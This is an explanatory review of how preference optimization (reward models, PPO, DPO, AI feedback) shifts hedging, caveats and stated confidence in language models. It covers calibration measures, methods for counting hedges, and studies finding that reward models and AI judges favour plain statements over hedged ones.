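# How preference optimization changes hedging, caveats and expressed confidence in language models

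## How preference optimization works and what calibration means

Preference optimization is a stage in training a language model. Developers collect pairs of the model's responses, ask people or other AI models which response in each pair is better, and adjust the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. The developers of most leading chat assistants have used some form of it since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Because the judges compare whole responses, the training can change anything that affects their choice, including the facts, the length, the layout and how sure the answer sounds.

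Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened. A model could answer "I think it was 1869, but I'm not sure," "The Suez Canal opened in 1869," or "It was definitely 1869." Phrases that weaken commitment to a claim, like "I think", are hedges, and phrases that strengthen it, like "definitely", are boosters. An answer with neither is a plain statement. All three answers give the same year, so they are either all right or all wrong. Which kind of answer preference optimization makes more common depends on what the judges chose, what the training signal captured from their choices, and how strongly the model was optimized for that signal.

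### From base model to preference pairs

Training begins with a base model, a network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues text, so it does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example that a base model might continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", extending the pattern. A base model hedges roughly as often as people do in similar text.

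Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People, or stronger models, write example answers, and developers train the base model on them with the same next-token loss as before, applied only to the answer. The model learns to respond to a question with an answer. It also picks up the habits of whoever wrote the examples, so if they often opened with "I think", the model will tend to do so too.

The SFT model then generates several responses to each prompt, and judges compare them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses per prompt over some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields between six and 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so these labels are noisy.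 The labels also leave out the contractors' reasons. If a contractor picks the plain answer about the canal over the hedged one, the label doesn't show whether brevity, tone or a belief about the date decided the choice.

### The reward model

Policy training generates far more responses than people could ever compare, so developers first train a stand-in for the judges. This reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score of a response to a prompt. Developers fit it to the preference pairs with a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a judge prefers one response to the other:

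$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the response that the judge chose, $y_r$ the one the judge rejected, and $r$ the score. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one, and large when the rejected one scores well above the chosen one. Suppose the labeler chose the plain answer, and the reward model scores it 1.5 and the hedged answer 1.0. That gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance that a judge prefers the plain answer, and the loss is 0.47. The loss would be 0.05 with a gap of 3, and 0.97 if the hedged answer scored 0.5 higher instead. Because the loss depends only on the gap, adding 10 to every score wouldn't change it, and a score of 1.5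 has no meaning by itself.

This loss favors a reward model that ranks responses the way the judges did. Correctness affects the scores only to the extent that the judges noticed it and chose accordingly. Suppose judges pick the plain answer over the hedged one 55% of the time when the facts in both are the same. The score gap that best fits those choices is the log of the odds, $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. This gap is small and due only to phrasing.

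### Training the policy

The last step trains the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy and is written $\pi$. The standard objective is to maximize the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

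The expected reward is the average score of the policy's own responses to prompts from a dataset $D$. Training raises it by making high-scoring responses more likely. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

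Some invented figures show the trade. Let the reference model give the hedged, plain and boosted answers probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, and let the reward model score them 1.0, 1.5 and 1.5. If the policy shifts 20 points of probability from the hedged answer to the plain one, the expected reward climbs from 1.35 to 1.45. The KL divergence of that shift is 0.12. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty comes to 0.012 and the shift is well worth making. With $\beta$ at 1 the penalty is 0.12, more than the reward gained, and a shift of that size does not pay. (The exact solution of the objective shows how a small gap in score can grow into a large one in behavior.)

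*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalizing a policy that moves away from the SFT model. First, the reward model was trained on the SFT model's responses and is accurate only for similar text, so a policy that produces very different text may get high scores for bad answers. Second, the penalty keeps responses varied, whereas a policy trained on reward alone could end up giving a single high-scoring answer. The penalty applies to changes in probability regardless of what they concern, so dropping "I think" can be penalized as much as changing the date. According to Lambert, many training runs for reasoning models now leave the penalty out.

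Several algorithms optimize this objective or something close to it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which trains an additional network, the value function, to estimate how much reward to expect. PPO makes a token more likely when the reward is above that estimate and less likely when it is below. It also clips each update, so that moving a token's probability by more than, say, 20% in one round does not improve the objective further.

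*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function and so avoids holding a second large network in memory. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each answer by how many of the group's standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model and no new responses during training. It trains the policy directly on the stored pairs, raising the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the reference model. It gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

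AI feedback replaces human judges with a language model and leaves most of the procedure unchanged. Training on human labels with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or RLAIF when the labels come from an AI. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, were the first to try it. A language model compared responses under a short list of written principles and supplied all the labels for harmlessness, while people still supplied those for helpfulness. In *RLHF vs. RLAIF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), the judge model reads two responses and assigns each a probability of being the better one. It does this twice with the order swapped, because the order can bias its choice, and the average becomes the label. Lee and colleagues also describe a shortcut without a reward model, in which the judge grades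 each response from 1 to 10 during training and the grade serves as the reward. Either way, any tendency the AI judge has to favor cautious or confident phrasing replaces that of the human labelers.

Current assistants go through more training stages than this outline includes. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert describes, uses about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Other recipes repeat the stages, reorder them, or train specialist models and merge them. A finished assistant may therefore hedge less than its base model for reasons unrelated to preferences. Comparing the model just before preference optimization with the model just after it isolates the effect of that stage.

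### Calibration

Fewer hedges need not be a bad thing. If a model knows the date, "I think" only clutters the answer. What matters is whether the confidence of its answers matches how often they are right, and calibration is the name for that match. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions, each at a confidence of 0.8: for a calibrated model, 80 of them should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence $p$:

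$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

A language model's "confidence" can refer to different things. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, distinguish the probabilities a model assigns to its output tokens from verbalized confidence, the number it outputs when asked how sure it is. Hedges and boosters in an ordinary answer are a third kind, and checking their calibration requires first deciding what number a phrase like "I think" stands for. Training can change one of these without changing the others, so a result about stated percentages may not apply to wording.

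The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. If a model states ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, they fall into a single bin with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.6, so the ECE is 0.30. If it states another ten answers at 50% confidence and eight are right, that bin also has a gap of 0.30, this time from too little confidence, and the ECE over all twenty answers is still 0.30.

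The result depends on the choice of bins, a dependence that *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) counts among the most noticeable weaknesses of ECE. If the same twenty answers go into one wide bin, the average confidence is 0.70 and the accuracy is 14 out of 20, also 0.70. The ECE drops to zero because the errors cancel out, even though they are all still there.

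ECE also leaves open whether confidence helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. For that, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a correct answer, picked at random, carries higher confidence than an incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The two measures can disagree completely, as ten answers with six right show under different patterns of confidence (the bins here are a tenth wide):

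| Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.37 | 1 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |

A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. The model with the worst ECE in the table assigns 99% to its right answers and 95% to its wrong ones, so a reader who knew this pattern could separate them without error.

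Accuracy is the same in every row, and it does little to constrain calibration. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right but states 100% confidence each time has an ECE of 0.20 and gives no warning of its 20 errors. A weaker model that gets 50 right and states 50% each time has an ECE of zero. Ordinary training can also produce an accurate but overconfident model. Guo and colleagues describe how this happens in classifiers. Once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the probabilities on those labels, so the network's confidence keeps rising.

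In preference optimization, neither the reward-model loss nor the KL-regularized objective has a term that compares how confident an answer sounds with how often such answers are right. If judges prefer confident wording for correct answers and cautious wording for doubtful ones, the reward will teach the policy that pattern. But if they prefer confident wording for all answers, the policy can come to sound more confident without becoming more accurate.

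## What counts as a hedge, a caveat or a confident statement

Whether training has made a model hedge less depends partly on what researchers count as hedging. "I think it was 1869" is clearly a hedge. "This may cause drowsiness" and "Consult a doctor" are harder to classify, and studies differ in how they treat them. A study that counts medical disclaimers as hedges could report a large fall in hedging even if the model's answers about dates have not changed.

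### The categories

| Category | What the words do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Weaken commitment to a claim | "I think it was 1869." |
| Booster | Strengthen commitment to a claim | "It was definitely 1869." |
| Plain statement | Make the claim with neither | "It was 1869." |
| Caveat or disclaimer | Limit how the user should use the answer | "I am not a doctor." |
| Abstention | Give no answer, for lack of knowledge | "I don't know when it opened." |
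| Refusal | Give no answer, for another reason such as harm | "I can't help with making that." |
| Verbalized confidence | State a number or grade when asked | "Confidence: 80%." |

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, call hedges "weakeners" and boosters "strengtheners", and many papers call both "epistemic markers". A single response can mix categories, such as the caveat and the hedge in "I'm not a doctor, but it's probably a sprain". Some phrases fall between categories, like "I'm pretty sure", which is firmer than "I think" and weaker than "I'm sure". Plain statements also convey confidence to readers, who relied on them about as often as on boosted ones in a test by Zhou and colleagues.

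### Hard cases

A typical hedge word like "may" doesn't always express doubt. A pharmacist can be entirely sure that "This may cause drowsiness" is true, because it means that the drug makes some people drowsy and others not. One test is to paraphrase the sentence without "may". "This makes some people drowsy" means much the same, so "may" describes the drug. "The canal may have opened in 1869" has no such paraphrase, because the canal opened only once, so "may" expresses doubt there. If training led a model to list more side effects, a count of "may" would rise even though the model's answers had become no less certain.

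A model can give the correct dose of a medicine and still add "consult a doctor", so this caveat doesn't necessarily express doubt. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, asked 41 models for mental health recommendations and recorded separately whether each response recommended professional consultation and whether it included an AI or medical disclaimer. A study that counted the two together could miss a fall in one if the other rose. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. Disclaimers are only one kind of caveat, so this fall doesn't show whether the models expressed less doubt about their medical claims.

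"There is no single answer" can be a hedge, an evasion or a plain fact, depending on the question. It is a reasonable reply when someone asks for the best programming language, but an evasion when they ask who wrote *Hamlet*. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026) used an AI judge to grade hedging from 0 to 4. When the prompt invited caveats, all three models in the experiment scored 3 on "How many continents are there?" The number does vary with the convention, so an accurate answer can look like heavy hedging.

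Hedged answers are easy to confuse with abstentions. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to classify free-form advice on personal dilemmas by whom it blamed. The model labeled 40% of the responses "no verdict", while human annotators gave that label to 15–19%, probably because the model treated hedged advice as no answer.

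The word "wait" is also hard to classify. It is common in the reasoning trace, the long working text that reasoning models generate before they answer. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, used it as one of nine surface signs of voiced uncertainty. But they found that when a model questioned its reasoning with no visible error to prompt it, the reasoning was wrong only about a quarter of the time.

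Many uses of "wait" seem to mark routine checking. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the correct answer through the reasoning trace and found that it often jumps at one point. "Wait" tends to introduce a new attempt before the jump and a re-check of a result already reached after it. Similarly, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that a model began sentences with "wait" and "but" about as often after it had settled on its answer as before. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found features inside a model, preceding "wait", that led it to restart, recall a fact, express uncertainty or double-check.

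Hedge words in reasoning traces carry some information about whether the answer is correct, once checking words are set apart. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) counted phrases like "not sure" separately from phrases like "let me check". Traces without any hedge ended in a correct answer 96% of the time, compared with about 80% for all traces. But a count of hedges in answers should exclude the trace, because it is working text, and a model can hedge at length there and then answer without hedging.

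### Ways of counting and their errors

The simplest method is a word list. To score explanations of moral verdicts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used twelve hedges, among them "seem", "might", "may", "perhaps" and "probably", and seven boosters, among them "clearly" and "definitely". Their score is the difference per 100 words:

$$\text{net stance} = \frac{\text{boosters} - \text{hedges}}{\text{words}} \times 100$$

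A 150-word explanation with one booster and four hedges scores −2. A negation rule discards any match that has "not", "never" or a similar word among the three words before it, so "not clearly wrong" does not count as confident. However, the rule does not count the doubt in "not clearly" as a hedge.

A short list also misses a lot. It finds no hedge in "I think it was 1869, but I'm not sure", because it includes neither "think" nor "sure", but it finds one in "may cause drowsiness". A longer list can count words that don't express doubt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but read 200 uses and found that none expressed doubt. "Your reaction is reasonable", for example, states a judgment. They also left out "would" and "should", because these words usually express obligation or a hypothetical. Subtracting hedges from boosters loses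 information too, because a text with three of each scores zero, the same as a text with none.

Zhou and colleagues put 49 prompts and 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models, read the responses, and hand-coded search patterns for the hedges and boosters they found. They checked a random 100 matches by hand and revised the patterns, repeating this six times until accuracy passed 90%. The final list had 76 boosters and 105 hedges, including phrases like "I'm not entirely sure" that a list of single words would miss.

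Some of these phrases belong to other categories in the table above. The second most common hedge, "I cannot provide a definitive answer", is often an abstention, and the boosters include "certainty level: high", which is verbalized confidence. The patterns also match the phrasing of models from 2023, and newer models may use other phrases. Pandey and colleagues therefore built a separate list for each model from 90 of its traces. An error rate of up to 10% matters little if the share of hedged answers falls by half. It could obscure a change of half a percentage point, however, unless the errors affect both models equally.

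AI annotators read each phrase in context, so they can in principle tell the two uses of "may" apart. They do well at finding markers. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, checked 300 samples by hand and found that 97% of the markers their annotator extracted were genuine and that it missed none. AI annotators are less reliable at grading how much a response hedges. The judge in *Demands Are All You Need* gave the same score as a human rater on 67% of responses and came within one point on 92%.

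It is even harder to decide whether a hedge is sincere. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) separates markers that tie a claim to evidence or limit its scope, such as "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds cautious without doing either. AI-written essays had about twice as much performed hesitancy per sentence as human essays. Some of that difference may come from the prompts, which asked the AI for honest engagement with uncertainty. The human writers, who wrote for magazines and websites, had no such instruction.

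The last method skips the wording of the answer and asks the model for its confidence. The reply is easy to record, but it can depend on the form of the question. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested small Qwen2.5 models with three formats:

- a number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea"
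- a choice to answer or pass, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

The rank correlations between formats were 0.13 (number and label), −0.07 (number and choice) and 0.25 (label and choice), where 1 would mean the same ordering of questions. They are low partly because the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, which leaves little variation to correlate. The models' choices also conflicted with their numbers, because they passed on 27% of the questions for which they had given 90 or more. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - 2(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive whenever $p$ exceeds two thirds, so at 90% confidence a model should always answer.

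Larger models are more consistent, at least when only the wording changes. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave a number between 0 and 1 in response to two similar wordings, and the numbers correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence averaged 0.91 on a measure of robustness to rewording the request, though verbal scales and models of up to 32 billion parameters were less stable. These results are compatible with those of Ghosh and colleagues, who changed the whole format and used models of at most 7 billion parameters. Comparing a model before and after training is safest with one fixed prompt.

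### Hedges in longer responses

Training can change how long responses are, and then the direction of a change in hedging can depend on the unit. Suppose the average response grows from 200 words to 400 and from four hedges to six:

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges per response | 4 | 6 | +50% |
| Hedges per 100 words | 2.0 | 1.5 | −25% |

Both rows are correct, because the longer response contains more hedges in total but fewer per 100 words. The 200 added words contain two hedges, or one per 100 words, which is half the original density.

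Neither row gives the share of claims that the model hedged. Suppose the short response contains ten claims and four are hedged, or 40%. If the long one contains 24 claims and six are hedged, the share falls to 25%. If most of the added text is examples and repetition, and the long response contains only 12 claims, the share rises to 50%. The claim is the natural unit for calibration because each claim is right or wrong, but counting claims requires another round of annotation. Looking only at the sentence that answers the question takes less work.

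Published figures use different units, so they can't be compared directly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report markers per 100 words, Bakhshi reports them per sentence, and Zhou and colleagues report the share of responses with at least one marker. A study that gives only one of these measures should also report how response length changed.

### Hedging on request

Models use hedges and boosters far more often when a prompt asks them to express their certainty. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, at most 5% of answers to an ordinary multiple-choice prompt contained a hedge or a booster, compared with about 65% when the prompt asked the model to express its certainty.

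*Demands Are All You Need* shows how far the wording of a request can move the result. The experiment put 100 questions to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in three versions. One invited caveats, one was the bare question, and one demanded a straight answer with "no maybes, no qualifiers". Average hedging on the scale from 0 to 4 was:

| Type of question | Caveats invited | Bare question | Straight answer demanded |
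|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Objective | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The title attributes the effect to how imperative the prompt is, but the prompts also differ in content, since one asks for caveats and another rules them out. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models follow instructions about hedging than that a firm tone reduces hedging. Indirect cues also affect hedging. When Flathers and colleagues presented the same cases as coming from a clinician, a relative or the patient, many models addressed the clinician as a colleague and gave the others simpler, more hedged advice.

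Hedging on request largely measures how well a model follows instructions, while spontaneous hedging is what users see when they just ask their question. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the other, because preference optimization could change them in opposite directions. For example, a model trained to follow instructions more closely might hedge more readily when asked to but less often otherwise.

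### Whether hedge words have stable meanings

A calibration check needs a number for each phrase, which could be the number people attach to it. But a model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it consistently. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility on 13 models and 11 datasets.

They first estimated the model's internal confidence in each sentence $s$ by sampling $K$ more responses to the same question and having an AI judge find those that contradict it:

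$$\mathrm{conf}(s) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of contradicting responses}}{K}$$

If two of ten new responses contradict a sentence, its confidence is 0.8. For one model and one dataset, the meaning of a phrase is the average confidence of the sentences that contain it. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it stands for a confidence of 0.8. This measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time counts as confident.

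The phrases' meanings were fairly stable within a dataset. The averages from one part of the data predicted the confidence of sentences in another part with a mean error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the averages were applied to a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The phrases also had similar meanings to one another. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their averages was typically 8% to 29% of the mean, so a model may be about as confident when it writes "perhaps" as when it writes "probably".

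The order of the phrases varied less between datasets, but much of that agreement came from Liu and Cohan counting the absence of a hedge as a phrase. With it included, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.68 or more for 11 of the 13 models. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it barely changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) had already found that both the confidence attached to a phrase and the ranking of phrases shift between datasets.

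In their main experiments, Liu and Cohan prompted models to use a marker when uncertain, so the results concern hedging on request, and spontaneous hedges might differ. On this evidence, readers learn more from whether a model hedges than from which phrase it uses. Counting hedged and unhedged claims is a reasonable way to measure a change in training, but a scale that sets "perhaps" at 50% and "probably" at 70% would need refitting for every model and task.

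## Rewards that penalize expressed uncertainty

If a hedged answer earns less reward than the same answer without the hedge, training pushes the policy to drop hedges. People often assume that hedged answers do earn less. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, asserts that human raters penalize responses that admit uncertainty, and that models therefore learn to sound sure of things they have no way of knowing, but the essay has no experiment to support this. Other researchers have tested the assumption on human labels, reward models and AI judges. Most found a penalty on hedges, but its size ranges from barely measurable in human labels to so large that a hedged right answer often loses to a plain wrong one. In tests that also included boosters, plain statements usually did better than both hedged and boosted ones.

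### Human labels and an early reward model

Zhou and colleagues searched four public preference datasets for hedges and boosters. Two came from OpenAI (answers written with the help of web searches, and summaries), one from Anthropic (dialogues labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness), and the fourth was a synthetic set of responses to instructions. They found more markers of both kinds in the rejected texts:

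| Share of texts containing | Rejected | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge | 5.02% | 4.47% |
| A booster | 2.95% | 2.72% |

These labels mildly favor plain text over both boosted and hedged text. Plain texts won 9% more often than boosted ones when the two were paired. Hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. A 9% difference means a split of at most about 54.5 to 45.5, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of less than 0.2. About 95% of the texts contain no hedge, so most pairs give a reward model no information about hedging.

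Wording may not explain even this small gap. Hedged answers are wrong more often than others, so an annotator who checked only the facts would still reject more of them. In Zhou and colleagues' multiple-choice test of nine models, 32% of answers with hedges were correct, compared with 53% of those with boosters. To isolate the effect of wording, a test has to change only the hedge or booster.

Zhou and colleagues did this with a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on the same kinds of data. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with responses built from 30 common templates, such as "I think it's". The average scores were:

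| Type of response | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 |
| Booster | 0.82 |
| Hedge | −1.86 |

Plain statements also score highest here, well ahead of boosters, but the gaps are much larger than those in the labels. The score difference between a plain statement and a hedge is 5.89, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a 99.7% chance that a judge prefers the plain statement.

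The reward model may have magnified a faint preference in the labels, but the two measurements cover different text. In the datasets, a hedge is one phrase in a long response that differs from its rival in many other ways, and those differences dilute its effect. In the templates, only the phrase varies. Annotators comparing two one-line answers about a capital city might also favor the plain one by a wide margin, and the dataset results don't rule that out.

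### Confidence scores on identical answers

Leng and colleagues tested stated confidence in place of hedges. They started from RewardBench, a public set of prompts, each with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. To each response they added a line such as "Confidence: 8", with a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. An instruction before the prompt explained the scale. They compared four setups:

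| Setup | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Chosen, no score | Rejected, no score |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen, low score | Rejected, high score |
| Chosen with confidence | Chosen, high score | The same response, low score |
| Rejected with confidence | Rejected, high score | The same response, low score |

The answer-only setup checks that the reward model scores good responses above bad ones. The reversed setup gives the better response the lower stated confidence. In the last two setups, the responses are identical except for the confidence number, so any difference in reward must come from that number.

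Leng and colleagues first ran the test on ArmoRM, a reward model for PPO training, and Tulu 2 DPO, a policy trained with direct preference optimization. A DPO policy can act as a reward model because the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model can be used as the reward. Without confidence scores, both models usually ranked the chosen response first. In the reversed setup, they ranked the rejected response first much more often. When the two responses were identical, they consistently gave the higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the response was chosen or rejected.

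A high reward for confidence is reasonable on a good response, so the setup with two copies of a rejected response is the most telling. A well-behaved reward model would score the low-confidence copy higher there, and these models did the opposite. (RewardBench also rejects some responses for reasons other than factual error, so "rejected" does not always mean "wrong".)

The source of this preference is unclear. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain prompts that ask for a confidence score or responses that give one, so the reward models can't have learned the preference from many labeled examples. The models may have generalized from confident wording, or they may treat a high number near the end of a response as a sign of quality, as in a product review. If the second explanation is right, the result applies to numeric scores but is little evidence about phrases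 like "I think".

### Hedged answers in newer reward models

The strongest evidence on phrases comes from Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*. They began by setting out how a reward model that is capable of a task ought to rank four versions of an answer. Let $C$ be a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $+U$ the addition of expressed uncertainty:

$$r(C) \;\ge\; r(C+U) \;\ge\; r(I+U) \;\ge\; r(I)$$

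The first inequality allows a penalty for hedging a correct answer. The second puts correctness above tone, since even a hedged correct answer should beat a wrong one. Under the third, a wrong answer does less harm when it is hedged.

They tested five reward models on questions from MMLU (academic subjects), GSM8K-MC (multiple-choice school mathematics), PlausibleQA (factual questions with tempting wrong answers) and BigBench (a mixture of tasks). Three of the models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. Each answer had a direct version, "The answer is…", and a hedged version, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…".

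The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four sets of questions. The penalty is the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when only the correct answer is hedged.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong | Hedged correct beats direct wrong | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.7–10.0% | 26.5–66.8% | 27.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 3.3–23.9% | 46.7–62.8% | 23.1 |
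| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 1.8–10.3% | 24.4–31.7% | 30.6 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 5.6–62.6% | 35.1–77.7% | 22.6 |
| OpenAssistant | 26.7–38.9% | 32.0–46.0% | 9.4 |

The last inequality in the ranking places a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one. The hedged answer won more than half the time in only one of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA. On the mathematics questions, the leaderboard-topping Skywork model gave the direct wrong answer the higher score more than 99% of the time.

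The reward models also often score a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one. The average penalty over the five models is 22.6 points, and in 15 of the 20 combinations the direct wrong answer scored higher on most questions. For the top Skywork model on mathematics, it scored higher on 73.5% of questions.

The older OpenAssistant model has the smallest penalty, but this doesn't show that it treats hedges more fairly. Its accuracy on these questions is close to 50% even without hedges, so it has little accuracy to lose, and it still scored the direct version of a wrong answer higher in most cases.

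The hedging test used only one hedge, a fairly strong one, so "probably" might lower the score less. The hedged version is also seven words longer, and Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models give long answers lower scores. The extra length is unlikely to explain much of the penalty, though, because their length test compared answers of about 170 and 480 words. The answers in the hedging test are also short and either right or wrong, unlike the answers to most requests to a chat assistant.

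Fein and colleagues repeated the test of stated confidence with the words "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models favored particular numbers for no clear reason. For each question, they recorded which label earned the correct answer the most reward and whether the reward model could identify that answer. The rank correlation between the best-rewarded label and the model's success was 0.35 for the best model, between 0.07 and 0.27 for three others, and zero for the OpenAssistant model. So some reward models favor confidence more on questions they can answer, but the link is weak.

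### AI judges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that measures how AI judges treat hedges and boosters. GPT-4o added these markers to existing answers without changing the content. The markers were the 20 most common of each kind in the lists of Zhou and colleagues.

In one part of the benchmark, the judge sees a question, a reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response is correct. The table shows how often five judges accepted GPT-4's correct answers:

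| Judge | Plain | Boosted | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Four of the five judges accepted plain answers most often, then boosted ones, then hedged ones, which is the same order as the OpenAssistant reward model. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception and accepted hedged answers slightly more often. The judges had the reference answer, so they could have ignored the wording.

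Part of the drop may come from the wording of the markers rather than from judges penalizing uncertainty itself. EMBER drew its markers in proportion to how often models use them, and one of the most common is "I cannot provide a definitive answer". A response that begins this way and then gives an answer nearly contradicts itself, and a judge could fairly read it as an abstention. The large drops for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o may therefore be larger than a simple "I think" would cause.

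The other part of EMBER resembles preference labeling more closely. The judge sees two responses to an instruction, one correct and one incorrect, and must pick the correct one. GPT-4o succeeded 93.3% of the time when both were plain, and 88.3% when only the correct one had a hedge. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is worse than guessing. Larger judges were generally less affected, and changing the judge's prompt reduced the effect but did not remove it.

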